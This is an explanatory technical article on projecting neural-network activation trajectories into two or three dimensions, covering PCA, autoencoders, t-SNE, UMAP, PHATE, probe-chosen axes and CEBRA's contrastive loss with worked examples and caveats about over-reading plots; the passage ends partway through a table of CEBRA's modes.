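# Low-dimensional embeddings of activation trajectories in neural networks

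## What an activation trajectory is and why it has to be projected

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers called an activation. In order, the activations form a path, called an activation trajectory, through a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In most language models, that means thousands of dimensions. To view this path, researchers reduce each activation to two or three coordinates and connect the resulting points with a line. These coordinates are a low-dimensional embedding of the trajectory. Researchers have used such plots to argue that some networks settle into stable states while others spread out over several candidate answers. Whether a plot supports such a claim depends on how it was made, starting with which numbers were taken from the network.

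### From a piece of text to a path

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the token embedding (the word "embedding" has nothing to do here with plots). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds its own output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this to one token's vector $h$:

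$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) fed it short passages from Wikipedia and read the residual stream twice in every layer, once before attention and once before the MLP. Each token therefore gives 64 vectors, or 262,144 numbers. The first vector is the token embedding. The last is read just before the final MLP, so the trajectory doesn't include that MLP's output.

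These 64 vectors form a trajectory when taken in order. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, write a trajectory as $\tau = (h^{(0)}, h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(L)})$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Shuffling the vectors leaves the cloud of points unchanged but changes the length of the path and the angles at which it turns. Both are full-dimensional metrics, computed on the original vectors without a plot. The length is the sum of $\lVert h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)} \rVert$ over the layers, and each turning angle is the angle between one step and the next.

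A picture requires a choice of directions. Plotting two of the 4,096 numbers against each other would show an arbitrary slice because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged axes. Rotating it, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore compute the projection from the data, most often with PCA (principal component analysis), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, or with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

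Projecting a trajectory onto the two dimensions of a flat plot can lose much of its information. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) followed models sentence by sentence and found that 40 directions held only about half of the variance. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the loss by its effect on the output. They projected the vectors of a 1,024-dimensional GPT-2 model onto a smaller set of directions after each layer, and the predictions stayed close to the original with as few as about 256 directions.

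### Four things that can stand in for time

The points of a trajectory need an order, and in a neural network that order seldom comes from ordinary time. In the Llama case, Sarfati and colleagues order the points by layer number, from 1 to 24, and call it "time." The analogy is imperfect because each layer has its own weights, so a different function acts at each step, and the path ends at the last layer. Each step also depends on more than the current point, because attention draws on the other tokens. The last tokens of two passages could therefore have the same activation at layer 10 and different activations at layer 11.

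Token position can also serve as the index, in which case the layer stays fixed and the path runs along the text. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, takes the final-layer vector at each token while a model writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) keeps both indices, $h_{\ell,t}$ for layer $\ell$ and token $t$, giving a separate path for every layer, up to 15,000 tokens long. A 100-token passage read at all 64 points in Llama gives a grid of 6,400 vectors, in which a layer trajectory is a column and a token trajectory is a row. The model does not produce each vector in a row by adding to the previous one. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that the direction of movement barely persists from word to word at the layer used for prediction, and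 concludes that the model computes each position afresh from the whole context.

Some models apply the same weights repeatedly, so the index of their trajectory is the recurrent step. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) study two methods, COCONUT and CODI, that train a small GPT-2 model to work on a maths problem without writing words, by feeding its last internal vector back in as the next input. Six rounds give a path of six points in 768 dimensions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) plots paths for models such as Ouro and Huginn-0125, which send a token through the same layers repeatedly. Terms from dynamical systems, such as "attractor" and "fixed point", fit these models better than they fit a stack of 32 different layers.

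Finally, the index can be the training step. The input stays the same while the weights change, and each saved copy of the network contributes one point. Fernando and Guitchounts suspect that the paths they saw in Llama formed during training, but they studied only the finished model. Paths from two separately trained networks must be aligned before they can be plotted together, because the axes of one have no fixed relation to the axes of the other.

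### Choices made before any projection

Two groups can study the same model with the same index and still produce different plots. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes more of the options than most papers do. The table compares its procedure with three others that follow vectors through the layers.

| Study | Models | Token | Readings | Fitting of the linear map |
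|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B | last | 64, two per layer | one PCA over all passages and layers |
| Sarfati and colleagues | mainly GPT-2 medium | last | 24, one after each layer | separate axes for each layer |
| Pandey and colleagues | GPT-2 small, TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-1.5B | mean over the prompt | 13, 23 or 29, including the embedding | one PCA fitted to the embeddings, reused for all layers |
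| Ning and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, LLaMa-7B | all, often without the first | up to six per layer | one PCA over the vectors selected for a plot |

The argument for using the last token is that the model predicts the next word from that token's vector alone. With this choice, any two passages that end in the same token start their paths at the same point in Llama, whatever came before, because Llama adds no position information to the embedding. Pandey and colleagues prefer the mean because it depends less on position and lets them compare prompts of different lengths. But outliers can distort a mean. Ning and colleagues found that through the middle layers of both their models, the vector at the first position is so much longer than the rest that it hides all other structure in a plot, so they often leave it out. The prompts in the study by Pandey and colleagues are 5–15 tokens long, so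 the first vector could weigh heavily in the mean unless it is removed.

What a plot shows also depends on where in each layer the activations are read. Ning and colleagues read them at six points per layer: the rescaled inputs to attention and to the MLP, the raw outputs of both, and the residual stream after each addition. Only the residual stream gives positions along the path. The raw outputs are the steps between those positions, so a line through them is not the trajectory, even though both plots may be labeled "layer by layer".

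Centring and scaling also affect the plot. Fernando and Guitchounts subtract a single mean from all their vectors. Since activations in Llama grow with depth, some of the movement in their plots reflects a change in length rather than direction. Ning and colleagues often scale every vector to unit length because they found that the long vectors of the late layers otherwise dominate. They skip the centring to keep the origin in place. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* subtracts a separate mean for every prompt and layer. This suits its purpose of measuring the spread within a response, but it also removes any difference between two prompts in the average position of their paths.

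Using the same map for all layers matters most when plotting a path across them, because a horizontal move then means the same thing at layer 3 and at layer 30. If each layer has its own map, the horizontal axis changes direction between layers, and the path may bend because the axes turned. Sarfati and colleagues found that their leading axes turn only slightly from one layer to the next, and they plot whole paths using the final layer's axes for every layer.

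Pandey and colleagues fit their map to the token embeddings and then freeze it. They write that the plotted paths therefore reflect actual distances, which seems too strong. A linear projection can shorten distances but not lengthen them, and it removes any movement at right angles to the 50 directions they keep. Activations in later layers may not move along the directions in which the embeddings varied.

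Trajectories across tokens also require choosing how far apart to sample the points. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* takes one point per sentence, on the grounds that steps between single tokens are small and mostly reflect syntax. It then discards the smallest remaining steps as jitter. The resulting paths are cleaner, partly because of this filtering.

### A habit from neuroscience

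Neuroscientists drew such paths before the transformer existed. Once electrodes could record many neurons together, researchers had to ask what a population of neurons can show that the same neurons, studied one at a time, cannot. Cunningham and Yu (2014) open their review, *Dimensionality reduction for large-scale neural recordings*, with this question. One answer is to give each neuron an axis, so that the firing rates at one instant are a point and the activity of the whole population over a second or two is a path. In *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) review work that treats such activity as a computation in its own right. Fernando and Guitchounts cite that review as a model for their own approach and hope for a "neuroscience of AI".

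The data even have the same shape. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* begins with an array of neurons by time steps by trials, and the Llama study begins with an array of residual-stream units by layers by passages. In the premotor study, two principal components held 82% of the variance in one dataset and 89% in the other, whereas 40 directions held half the variance in the sentence-level work on language models. The comparison is not fair, because the premotor figures describe averages over repeated reaches to the same target, taken in a single 200-millisecond window, and averaging removes much of the variation that would need further dimensions. Still, a two-dimensional plot that misses a tenth or a fifth of the variance is a safer guide than one that misses more than half, so a reader used to relying on such plots in neuroscience should first check how much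 variance the plot captures.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting one

Neuroscientists have also distinguished fairly clearly between using plots to explore data and using them as evidence. *Understanding Sensory Information Processing Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings*, a review of sensory recordings, recommends low-dimensional plots as a way to "form intuitions and hypotheses" about data too large to take in otherwise. Yu's (2024) lecture slides, *Dimensionality Reduction*, list exploring large datasets separately from work on hypotheses about the structure of population activity. A distorted plot does little harm in exploration, since a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. But when a plot is offered as evidence, its distortions also affect the argument it supports.

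*Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) projects the paths of 400 generated texts onto three principal components and presents the resulting fan-shaped surface as "visual confirmation" that the paths lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved sheet of few dimensions inside the full space. The plot cannot confirm this because it shows only three components and omits how the vectors vary in the remaining thousands of dimensions. The paper's comparison with a random cloud of points is also too easy, because points that drift gradually in any direction will look more orderly than a random cloud. The claim needs to be tested against a null model, meaning data or a network that lacks the proposed structure but shares simpler properties such as gradual drift.

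Pandey and colleagues are more careful, computing all their numerical results on the original vectors and using projection only for display. Duraipandian and colleagues state the same rule, but they also draw a conclusion from a projection, taking two tight lobes in CODI's projected paths as a sign of "stable attractor-like organization".

Most of these projections also ignore the order of the vectors. PCA and UMAP treat them as an unordered set, and the researcher connects the projected points in sequence afterwards. CEBRA, a contrastive method from neuroscience, can use the time index while it learns the map. This may bring out real temporal structure, but it also makes an orderly path less surprising.

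Supporting a claim based on a suggestive shape therefore requires evidence from outside the plot. Mathematical theory can establish under which assumptions a method must recover the variables that generated the data, and which curves and loops it will produce from data with no meaningful dynamics. Tests on data with known structure show whether a method recovers that structure in practice, with finite samples and noise. Observations of trained networks, compared with proper null models, can show whether a shape recurs and whether training produced it. These kinds of evidence don't establish whether the network uses the geometry. Testing that requires changing an activation while the model is running and measuring the effect on later activations or the output.

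## Projections that keep variance or neighbours

Every projection method takes a table with one row per activation and one column per dimension, and returns a table with the same rows but only two columns. Besides PCA and UMAP, researchers use autoencoders, t-SNE and PHATE, or choose the directions themselves. Each method has its own rule about what to keep, which determines which features of a plotted path a reader can attribute to the network.

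### Principal component analysis

Fernando and Guitchounts give a typical recipe in their study of Llama. They stack all passages and all layers into one matrix, so that 1,000 passages with 64 readings each would give 64,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. They subtract the average row from every row and factorise the result with a singular value decomposition:

$$X_c = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the activation space. The first is the direction along which the rows vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The singular values $\sigma_k$, on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, measure how much the rows vary along each direction. Multiplying $X_c$ by the first two columns of $V$ gives the coordinates for the plot, and the share of the total variance that component $k$ holds is

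$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared distance between two points on the plot equals their squared distance in the full space minus their squared distance along the dropped directions. Two points that touch on the plot may therefore be far apart in the full space.

The variance share is an average over all the rows, so it can hide large differences between layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found that early layers spread their variance over more directions than late layers do, so a map may represent the end of a path much better than its beginning. They report the share for each layer, but for 100 components rather than the two they plot. The long vectors of the late layers also influence the principal directions more, because PCA is based on squared distances from the mean.

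Ning and colleagues apply PCA without centring the activations. The first component is then the direction in which the vectors extend furthest from the origin, which may be close to the average activation, and each component's share is of the total squared length instead of the variance. For some plots, they keep six components and draw all 15 pairs. In GPT-2, the pattern that token position produces in the activations is visible in every pair, so the usual plot of the first two components would have shown only part of it.

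### Five points on a bent path

A small example shows what a high variance share does and does not guarantee. Suppose a layer had only three dimensions, and five successive tokens gave these activations:

| Token | x | y | z | Position on the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | 0 | (−4, −2) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | (0, 2) |
| 5 | 4 | −2 | 0 | (4, −2) |

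Each column adds up to zero, so the points are already centred. The columns are uncorrelated, so the principal directions are the three axes. In a real network they would lie at an angle to the axes, but the arithmetic would be the same. The squared values add up to 32 for x, 16 for y and 2 for z, or 64%, 32% and 4% of the variance. PCA keeps x and y, so the plot retains 96% of the variance.

Tokens 1 and 5 are 8 units apart both in the original space and on the plot. Tokens 3 and 4 are 2 units apart in the original space, but the plot puts them in the same place. A reader would see an arch through four points and might conclude that the activations did not change between the third token and the fourth. The path length falls by 16%, from 14.5 to 12.1, although the plot omits only 4% of the variance.

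### Autoencoders with two middle units

PCA can only project onto a flat plane. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, can follow a curved surface. Fernando and Guitchounts trained one on the residual stream of Llama, using about 5.4 million vectors. The first half of the network, the encoder, narrows the 4,096 numbers in stages to two. The second half, the decoder, computes 4,096 numbers from those two. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared difference between each vector $x_i$ and the network's output $f(x_i)$:

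$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - f(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The two numbers in the autoencoder's middle layer become the coordinates for the plot. If every layer were linear, the lowest possible loss would come from the same plane that PCA finds.

An autoencoder's loss rewards good reconstruction and places almost no constraint on how the points are laid out in its middle layer. Stretching or bending that layout leaves the loss unchanged as long as the decoder can undo the change. Distances and curves on an autoencoder plot therefore depend partly on chance in training. Fernando and Guitchounts report that the distance between successive layers grows with depth in this two-dimensional space, which on its own would be weak evidence that the path speeds up. They also measured the steps in all 4,096 dimensions and found that they grow in the last third of the model, which is much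 better evidence.

### t-SNE

Neighbour embeddings sacrifice long distances to represent short ones. In t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, the first step turns distances into probabilities. For each point $x_i$, the method places a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ around it and asks how likely $x_i$ would be to pick each other point as its neighbour:

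$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The main setting is the perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours for each point. A point that gave equal probability to eight others and none to the rest would have a perplexity of 8. Typical values lie between 5 and 50. The algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the point has the requested perplexity, so the curve is wide where points are sparse and narrow where they are dense. It then combines the two probabilities for each pair into one value, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points.

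Pairs of points on the plot, at positions $y_i$ and $y_j$, get their own probabilities from a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The algorithm starts from random positions and moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs. Two points attract each other if they are too far apart on the plot for their similarity in the original space, and repel each other if they are too close. Separating two true neighbours adds much more to the mismatch than placing two unrelated points near each other.

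The second curve has a heavy tail because a flat plot does not have enough room for all the points at a moderate distance. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. Without the heavy tail, these points would crowd into the middle of the plot. The tail lets them move outwards. If we ignore the sums in the denominators and take $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, an original distance of 0.5 becomes 0.53 on the plot and a distance of 2 becomes 7.3, so a gap four times as wide becomes about fourteen times as wide. The method is therefore partly responsible for the wide white spaces between clusters.

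### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, reach a similar kind of plot through a graph. UMAP links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

$$w(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\, d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour has a weight of 1, however long it is. UMAP sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from $x_i$ add up to $\log_2 k$, which is 3 if $k$ is 8. When the two directions of a link have different weights $a$ and $b$, UMAP replaces both with $a + b - ab$.

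The algorithm usually computes the starting positions from the whole graph. It then repeatedly pulls linked points together, more strongly for heavier links, and pushes each point away from a random sample of the others. These forces reduce the cross-entropy between the weights in the graph and the closeness of the corresponding points on the plot.

Two UMAP settings matter most. The number of neighbours, $k$, determines the scale of the structure that UMAP represents. Low values preserve fine detail, and high values preserve the broad arrangement. The other setting, min-dist, controls how tightly points can pack together on the plot, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as an essentially aesthetic choice. They also show that low values of $k$ can produce apparent structure from sampling noise, as happened with points drawn at random from a solid cube, which has no finer structure.

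Short trajectories are especially prone to such errors. McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 points because the algorithm's approximations can then produce a poor layout. One passage in Llama yields a layer trajectory of 64 points, and the models that reason in six internal rounds yield only six. Pooling many passages helps, but the shape of each path then depends on the other paths in the pool.

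t-SNE and UMAP adjust to the local spacing of the points, which tends to even out the steps of a path. If activations change little between early layers and much more between later ones, the plot may still show steps of similar size. The axes of a UMAP plot have no specific meaning, so a move to the right does not correspond to a change along any particular direction in activation space.

Chance affects the layout, so repeating the analysis is a useful check. Ning and colleagues ran UMAP several times on the outputs of attention and MLP parts, and the two kinds of output occupied separate regions every time. But in some runs on LLaMa, a few distant outliers squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. Unusually long vectors could not explain the outliers, because the runs used cosine distance, which ignores vector length. Agreement between runs shows that a result is not an accident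 of one run, but the method could still introduce the same distortion every time. A later section covers experiments on data with a known structure, which can measure such distortions.

### PHATE

PHATE aims to preserve more of the overall arrangement by measuring how easily a random walker could move between points. Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, and Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) summarise the steps in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*. The method first computes a table of similarities between all pairs of points, which fall quickly with distance. Dividing each row by its sum gives a matrix $P$, whose entries are the probabilities that a walker at one point moves to another in one step. Raising $P$ to the power $t$ gives the probabilities after $t$ steps.

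Two points count as close if walkers starting from them end up with similar probabilities of being anywhere. PHATE compares the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\Phi_t(i,j) = \lVert \log P^t(i) - \log P^t(j) \rVert_2$$

The two ends of a horseshoe-shaped path can be close in a straight line but too far apart for a direct step. A walker then has to go all the way round, so the diffusion distance between them is large. Taking the logarithm of the probability that the walker reaches each destination makes rare destinations matter as much as common ones, so the difference between 0.001 and 0.0001 counts the same as that between 0.1 and 0.01.

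The last step, multidimensional scaling, searches for positions in two or three dimensions whose distances match these diffusion distances as closely as possible. Both large and small distances affect the match, which helps PHATE preserve long branches and gradual transitions. But diffusion distances depend on how densely the data fill the space between two points. They also depend on the number of steps $t$ in the walk, because a longer walk smooths over more detail. PHATE sets $t$ automatically, at the bend in the curve of the walk's entropy against $t$.

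### Planes that researchers choose

Sometimes researchers already know which distinction they want to see, such as the one between true and false statements. They can average the activations for each class and use the difference between the two averages as an axis:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

An activation's position along this axis is its projection onto $w$. A trained classifier can supply the direction instead. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a logistic probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction along which true and false statements separate, and used that direction as the horizontal axis. They then removed that component from the activations and used the direction of greatest remaining variance as the vertical axis.

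They also report how much of the variance each axis holds, which few studies do for a plot of this kind. These are some of their figures for layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the average over all nine tasks:

| Task | Truth direction | Second axis | Whole plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: one arithmetic operation | 1.01% | 32.56% | 33.57% |
| F0: one fact about a city | 17.01% | 29.25% | 46.26% |
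| F2: two facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% | 47.76% |
| F3: counting over two cities | 3.28% | 11.63% | 14.92% |
| F4: counting over five cities | 1.12% | 42.63% | 43.74% |
| Mean of nine tasks | 7.51% | 26.88% | 34.39% |

In task A1, the model reads equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", some of which are wrong. On the plot, correct and incorrect equations separate along a direction that accounts for about 1% of the variance. The whole plane accounts for about a third, nearly all of it on the second axis, which is unrelated to the labels by design.

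A direction can be important even if it holds a small share of the variance. The truth direction for A1 holds about 40 times as much as the average direction among 4,096, which would hold about 0.02%. A PCA plot of the same activations would probably still have missed it, because PCA ranks directions by variance and doesn't take into account which equations are correct.

An axis chosen with labels can separate the training examples even if the labels are random. Poulis and colleagues trained the A1 probe on 700 equations, and with 4,096 dimensions some direction will separate 700 points under almost any labelling. A clean separation is evidence only if it also appears in held-out examples. Poulis and colleagues tested their probes on the remaining 30% of each dataset.

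The eye can also miss a separation that exists, so overlap on a plot is a poor guide to how much information a direction carries. Poulis and colleagues describe true and false statements in F4 as almost indistinguishable on the plot. Yet the F4 probe scored 0.82 on held-out statements, meaning it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

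### Separate fits for separate layers

When researchers show a row of plots, one per layer, fitting a separate projection to each layer can mislead. If only tokens 3 and 4 of the five above move in the next layer, with their z values going from 1 and −1 to 3 and −3, the sums of squares become 32 for x, 16 for y and 18 for z. A new PCA then keeps x and z and drops y.

The arch becomes a cross. Tokens 1 and 5 seem to rise from the bottom of the plot to the middle, although neither has moved, and tokens 3 and 4, which were plotted at the same point, are now 6 units apart. The plot doesn't show that its vertical axis now represents a different direction. Even when both fits keep the same plane, PCA determines each direction only up to its sign, so one plot may be a mirror image of the other.

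Neighbour embeddings make this worse, because two runs differ even on identical data. To compare UMAP layouts, McInnes and colleagues first use Procrustes alignment, which shifts, scales and rotates one layout to match the other as closely as possible. This works if both layouts show the same points in roughly the same arrangement. It cannot remove a difference in what the two fits preserved. For example, no rotation turns the cross back into the arch. Alignment would also remove a rotation or expansion that had taken place in the network itself.

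Poulis and colleagues compute a new mean, truth direction and second axis for each layer, so each of their plots shows a different plane, and positions can't be compared directly between plots. For simple factual statements, they found that the truth directions in early layers point in different directions from those in late layers. Using the plane from layer 25 for every layer would make positions comparable, but it could hide any separation between true and false statements at layer 8.

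A single map for all layers avoids this, but differences between layers may then dominate both components and obscure differences between passages. If so, it is better to compare distances and angles in the full space than to make a second set of plots.

### Drawing the line through the points

Shuffling the rows of the matrix would not change the coordinates PCA gives each row. The autoencoder of Fernando and Guitchounts likewise treats each reading as a separate example, and t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE work from the distances between points. With all these methods, the researcher uses the time index only to draw the line connecting the points.

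Connecting the dots for the five tokens in order from 1 to 5 gives an arch. Connecting them in the order 1, 5, 2, 3, 4, without changing the projection, gives a line that runs along the bottom, turns back to the centre and climbs.

Plotted paths often look smooth because successive activations tend to be close together and most projections place nearby vectors near each other. The smoothness shows that the steps were small compared with the spread of the data, which is also true of many random processes. PCA turns a long random walk into regular curves, as a later section explains.

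A layered model has no activation halfway between layer 10 and layer 11, so a line drawn between their points only shows the order of the layers. On a t-SNE or UMAP plot, the line may cross a wide gap whose size depends mostly on the projection method.

Some variants of PHATE build time order into the map. M-PHATE, which Gigante and colleagues designed for networks in training, adds links between the same unit at different training steps before the random walk begins. t-PHATE accounts for how a signal correlates with itself over time. *Deep multimodal representations and classification of first-episode psychosis via live face processing* uses t-PHATE to plot the states of a recurrent network in three dimensions.

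## Contrastive embeddings: how CEBRA learns a map from pairs of moments

CEBRA builds time into the map more directly than M-PHATE or t-PHATE. A researcher specifies which pairs of moments belong together, such as moments a quarter of a second apart. CEBRA then trains a neural network to place the moments in each pair close together and other moments further away. Methods that learn from such comparisons are called contrastive.

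*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduces CEBRA, a method designed for recordings of brain activity. In one of the paper's datasets, a rat runs back and forth along a 1.6-metre track while electrodes record 48 to 120 neurons in its hippocampus, a brain region where many neurons fire only at particular places. Each row of the data covers 25 milliseconds and contains one spike count per neuron. These rows correspond to a network's activations.

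### From a window of activity to a point on a sphere

The encoder is the network that computes the coordinates. For the rat data, it takes a window of ten consecutive rows, or 250 milliseconds, and reduces it to a single output through five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer combines a few neighbouring time steps, using the same weights at every position. The first layer combines two steps and each of the other four combines three, so one output depends on 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 rows. For synthetic data without a time dimension, Schneider and colleagues used a window of one row and an ordinary four-layer network.

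The encoder then divides its output vector by the vector's length, so every point is at distance 1 from the origin. With three output numbers, the points lie on the surface of a sphere and the map has only two dimensions, so CEBRA's *Models and Criteria* recommends at least three output numbers for encoders that normalise. A long path on a sphere has to curve and may come back close to its starting point, so a curved path on such a plot is not a finding in itself.

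Choosing which axes to plot also becomes a problem when the embedding has more than three outputs. The default is eight, and the figures in the paper show the first three. Unlike principal components, CEBRA's outputs have no order of importance. Its usual loss depends only on the angles between output vectors, so rotating all of them together would leave the loss unchanged. The first three outputs therefore give an arbitrary projection of the embedding.

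Successive windows share nine of their ten rows, so even an untrained encoder would tend to map them to nearby points. Some of the smoothness of a CEBRA path therefore comes from this overlap. After training, the encoder can also place new data on the map, so a researcher can check whether a shape found in some trials also appears in others.

### The loss

To train the encoder, CEBRA repeatedly draws a batch of moments, called references. Each reference comes with a positive, a moment that the encoder should map close to it, and the two form a positive pair. The batch also contains negatives, which by default are random moments from the whole recording. With a batch size of 512, CEBRA compares each reference with its own positive and with all 512 negatives, so one batch gives 512 positive similarities and 262,144 negative ones.

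The usual similarity between two points is the dot product of their unit vectors. It is 1 for identical points, 0 for points at right angles and −1 for opposite points. Dividing it by a number $\tau$, the temperature, gives the score

$$\psi(x, y) = \phi(f(x), f'(y))/\tau$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the encoders for the two windows $x$ and $y$ (in a single recording they are the same network) and $\phi$ is the similarity. Schneider and colleagues write the loss, a form of InfoNCE, as

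$$\mathbb{E}_{\substack{x \sim p(x),\; y_+ \sim p(y|x) \\ y_1, \dots, y_n \sim q(y|x)}} \left[ -\psi(x, y_+) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x, y_i)} \right]$$

Here the distribution $p(y|x)$ supplies the positive $y_+$, and $q(y|x)$ supplies the negatives $y_1$ to $y_n$. The first term falls as the positive moves towards the reference, and the second falls as the negatives move away from it.

The sum includes only the negatives, so the positive does not appear in the denominator when the expression is rewritten as a fraction. The code printed with the paper computes the same thing, and so does the formula in the preprint, Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*. Other versions of InfoNCE include the positive. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, give one that, in the same notation,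 becomes

$$-\log \frac{e^{\psi(x, y_+)}}{e^{\psi(x, y_+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x, y_i)}}$$

The fraction in this version is the probability of picking the positive from a set containing it and the negatives, so the loss can't fall below zero, whereas CEBRA's can. With 512 negatives and a temperature of 1, the two losses differ little, because including the positive would add at most 1.4% to the sum. At low temperatures the difference can be large.

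### One loss value by hand

Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9 with the reference, and two negatives have similarities of 0.2 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, CEBRA's loss is

$$-0.9 + \log(e^{0.2} + e^{-0.5}) = -0.9 + \log(1.221 + 0.607) = -0.297$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the three scores become 9, 2 and −5, and the loss is

$$-9 + \log(e^{2} + e^{-5}) = -9 + \log(7.389 + 0.007) = -6.999$$

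| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CEBRA's loss | −0.297 | −6.999 |
| Loss with the positive in the denominator | 0.556 | 0.0009 |
| Nearer negative's share of the sum | 66.8% | 99.9% |
| Farther negative's share of the sum | 33.2% | 0.1% |

The points are in the same places in both columns, so the drop from −0.297 to −6.999 does not mean the embedding improved. Losses from runs at different temperatures are not comparable.

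The last two rows show how temperature affects training. Each negative's share of the sum is also its share of the total push away from the reference. The farther negative receives a third of the push at a temperature of 1 but almost none at 0.1, where training concentrates on separating the reference from the closest negatives. A low temperature therefore favours fine local distinctions. CEBRA's documentation lists a constant temperature of 1 as the default. Users can instead let training adjust the temperature, with a default lower limit of 0.1.

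### What a distance on the map means

The supplementary notes to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* derive the scores that give the lowest possible loss when the supply of negatives is unlimited:

$$\psi^*(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + C(x)$$

The constant $C(x)$ can differ between references but is the same for every $y$. Two moments should therefore be close on the map if they are much more likely to be drawn as a positive pair than as a reference and a negative. These probabilities depend on both the data and the researcher's rule for drawing pairs, so distances in a CEBRA plot do too. The next section covers identifiability, which is whether an encoder that reaches this minimum also recovers the variables that generated the data.

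The temperature limits how closely the encoder can match this formula. With unit vectors, a score lies between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$. At a temperature of 1, the highest and lowest scores differ by 2, so the map can represent ratios only up to $e^2$, or about 7. It cannot represent a next moment that is a thousand times as likely to be the positive as a typical moment in the recording. At a temperature of 0.1, the limit rises to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

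Schneider and colleagues also use the loss to measure fit, after subtracting $\log n$ to adjust for the number of negatives. An encoder that sends every moment to the same point scores 0, and lower scores are better. They compare models trained with different labels and treat the label that gives the lowest loss as the most informative. For the rat, this was position combined with running direction.

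This comparison favours detailed labels. If the rat runs equally often in both directions, a positive that only has to match in direction can come from half the recording. The loss can never fall below $-\log 2$, or −0.69, however clearly the neurons signal direction. Position divides the recording more finely, which allows lower values. Comparing each label with a shuffled copy of itself is fairer, because shuffling keeps the label's values and only breaks their link to the neural activity. Schneider and colleagues also ran this comparison, and the shuffled labels gave considerably higher losses.

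### Three ways of choosing pairs

CEBRA has three modes, and the choice between them determines which moments the training treats as the same.

| Mode | Positive for a reference at time $t$ | What counts as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | the moment at $t + \Delta$ | moments a fixed interval apart |
| Labels | a moment with the same or a similar label, from any time | moments that share a behaviour or condition |
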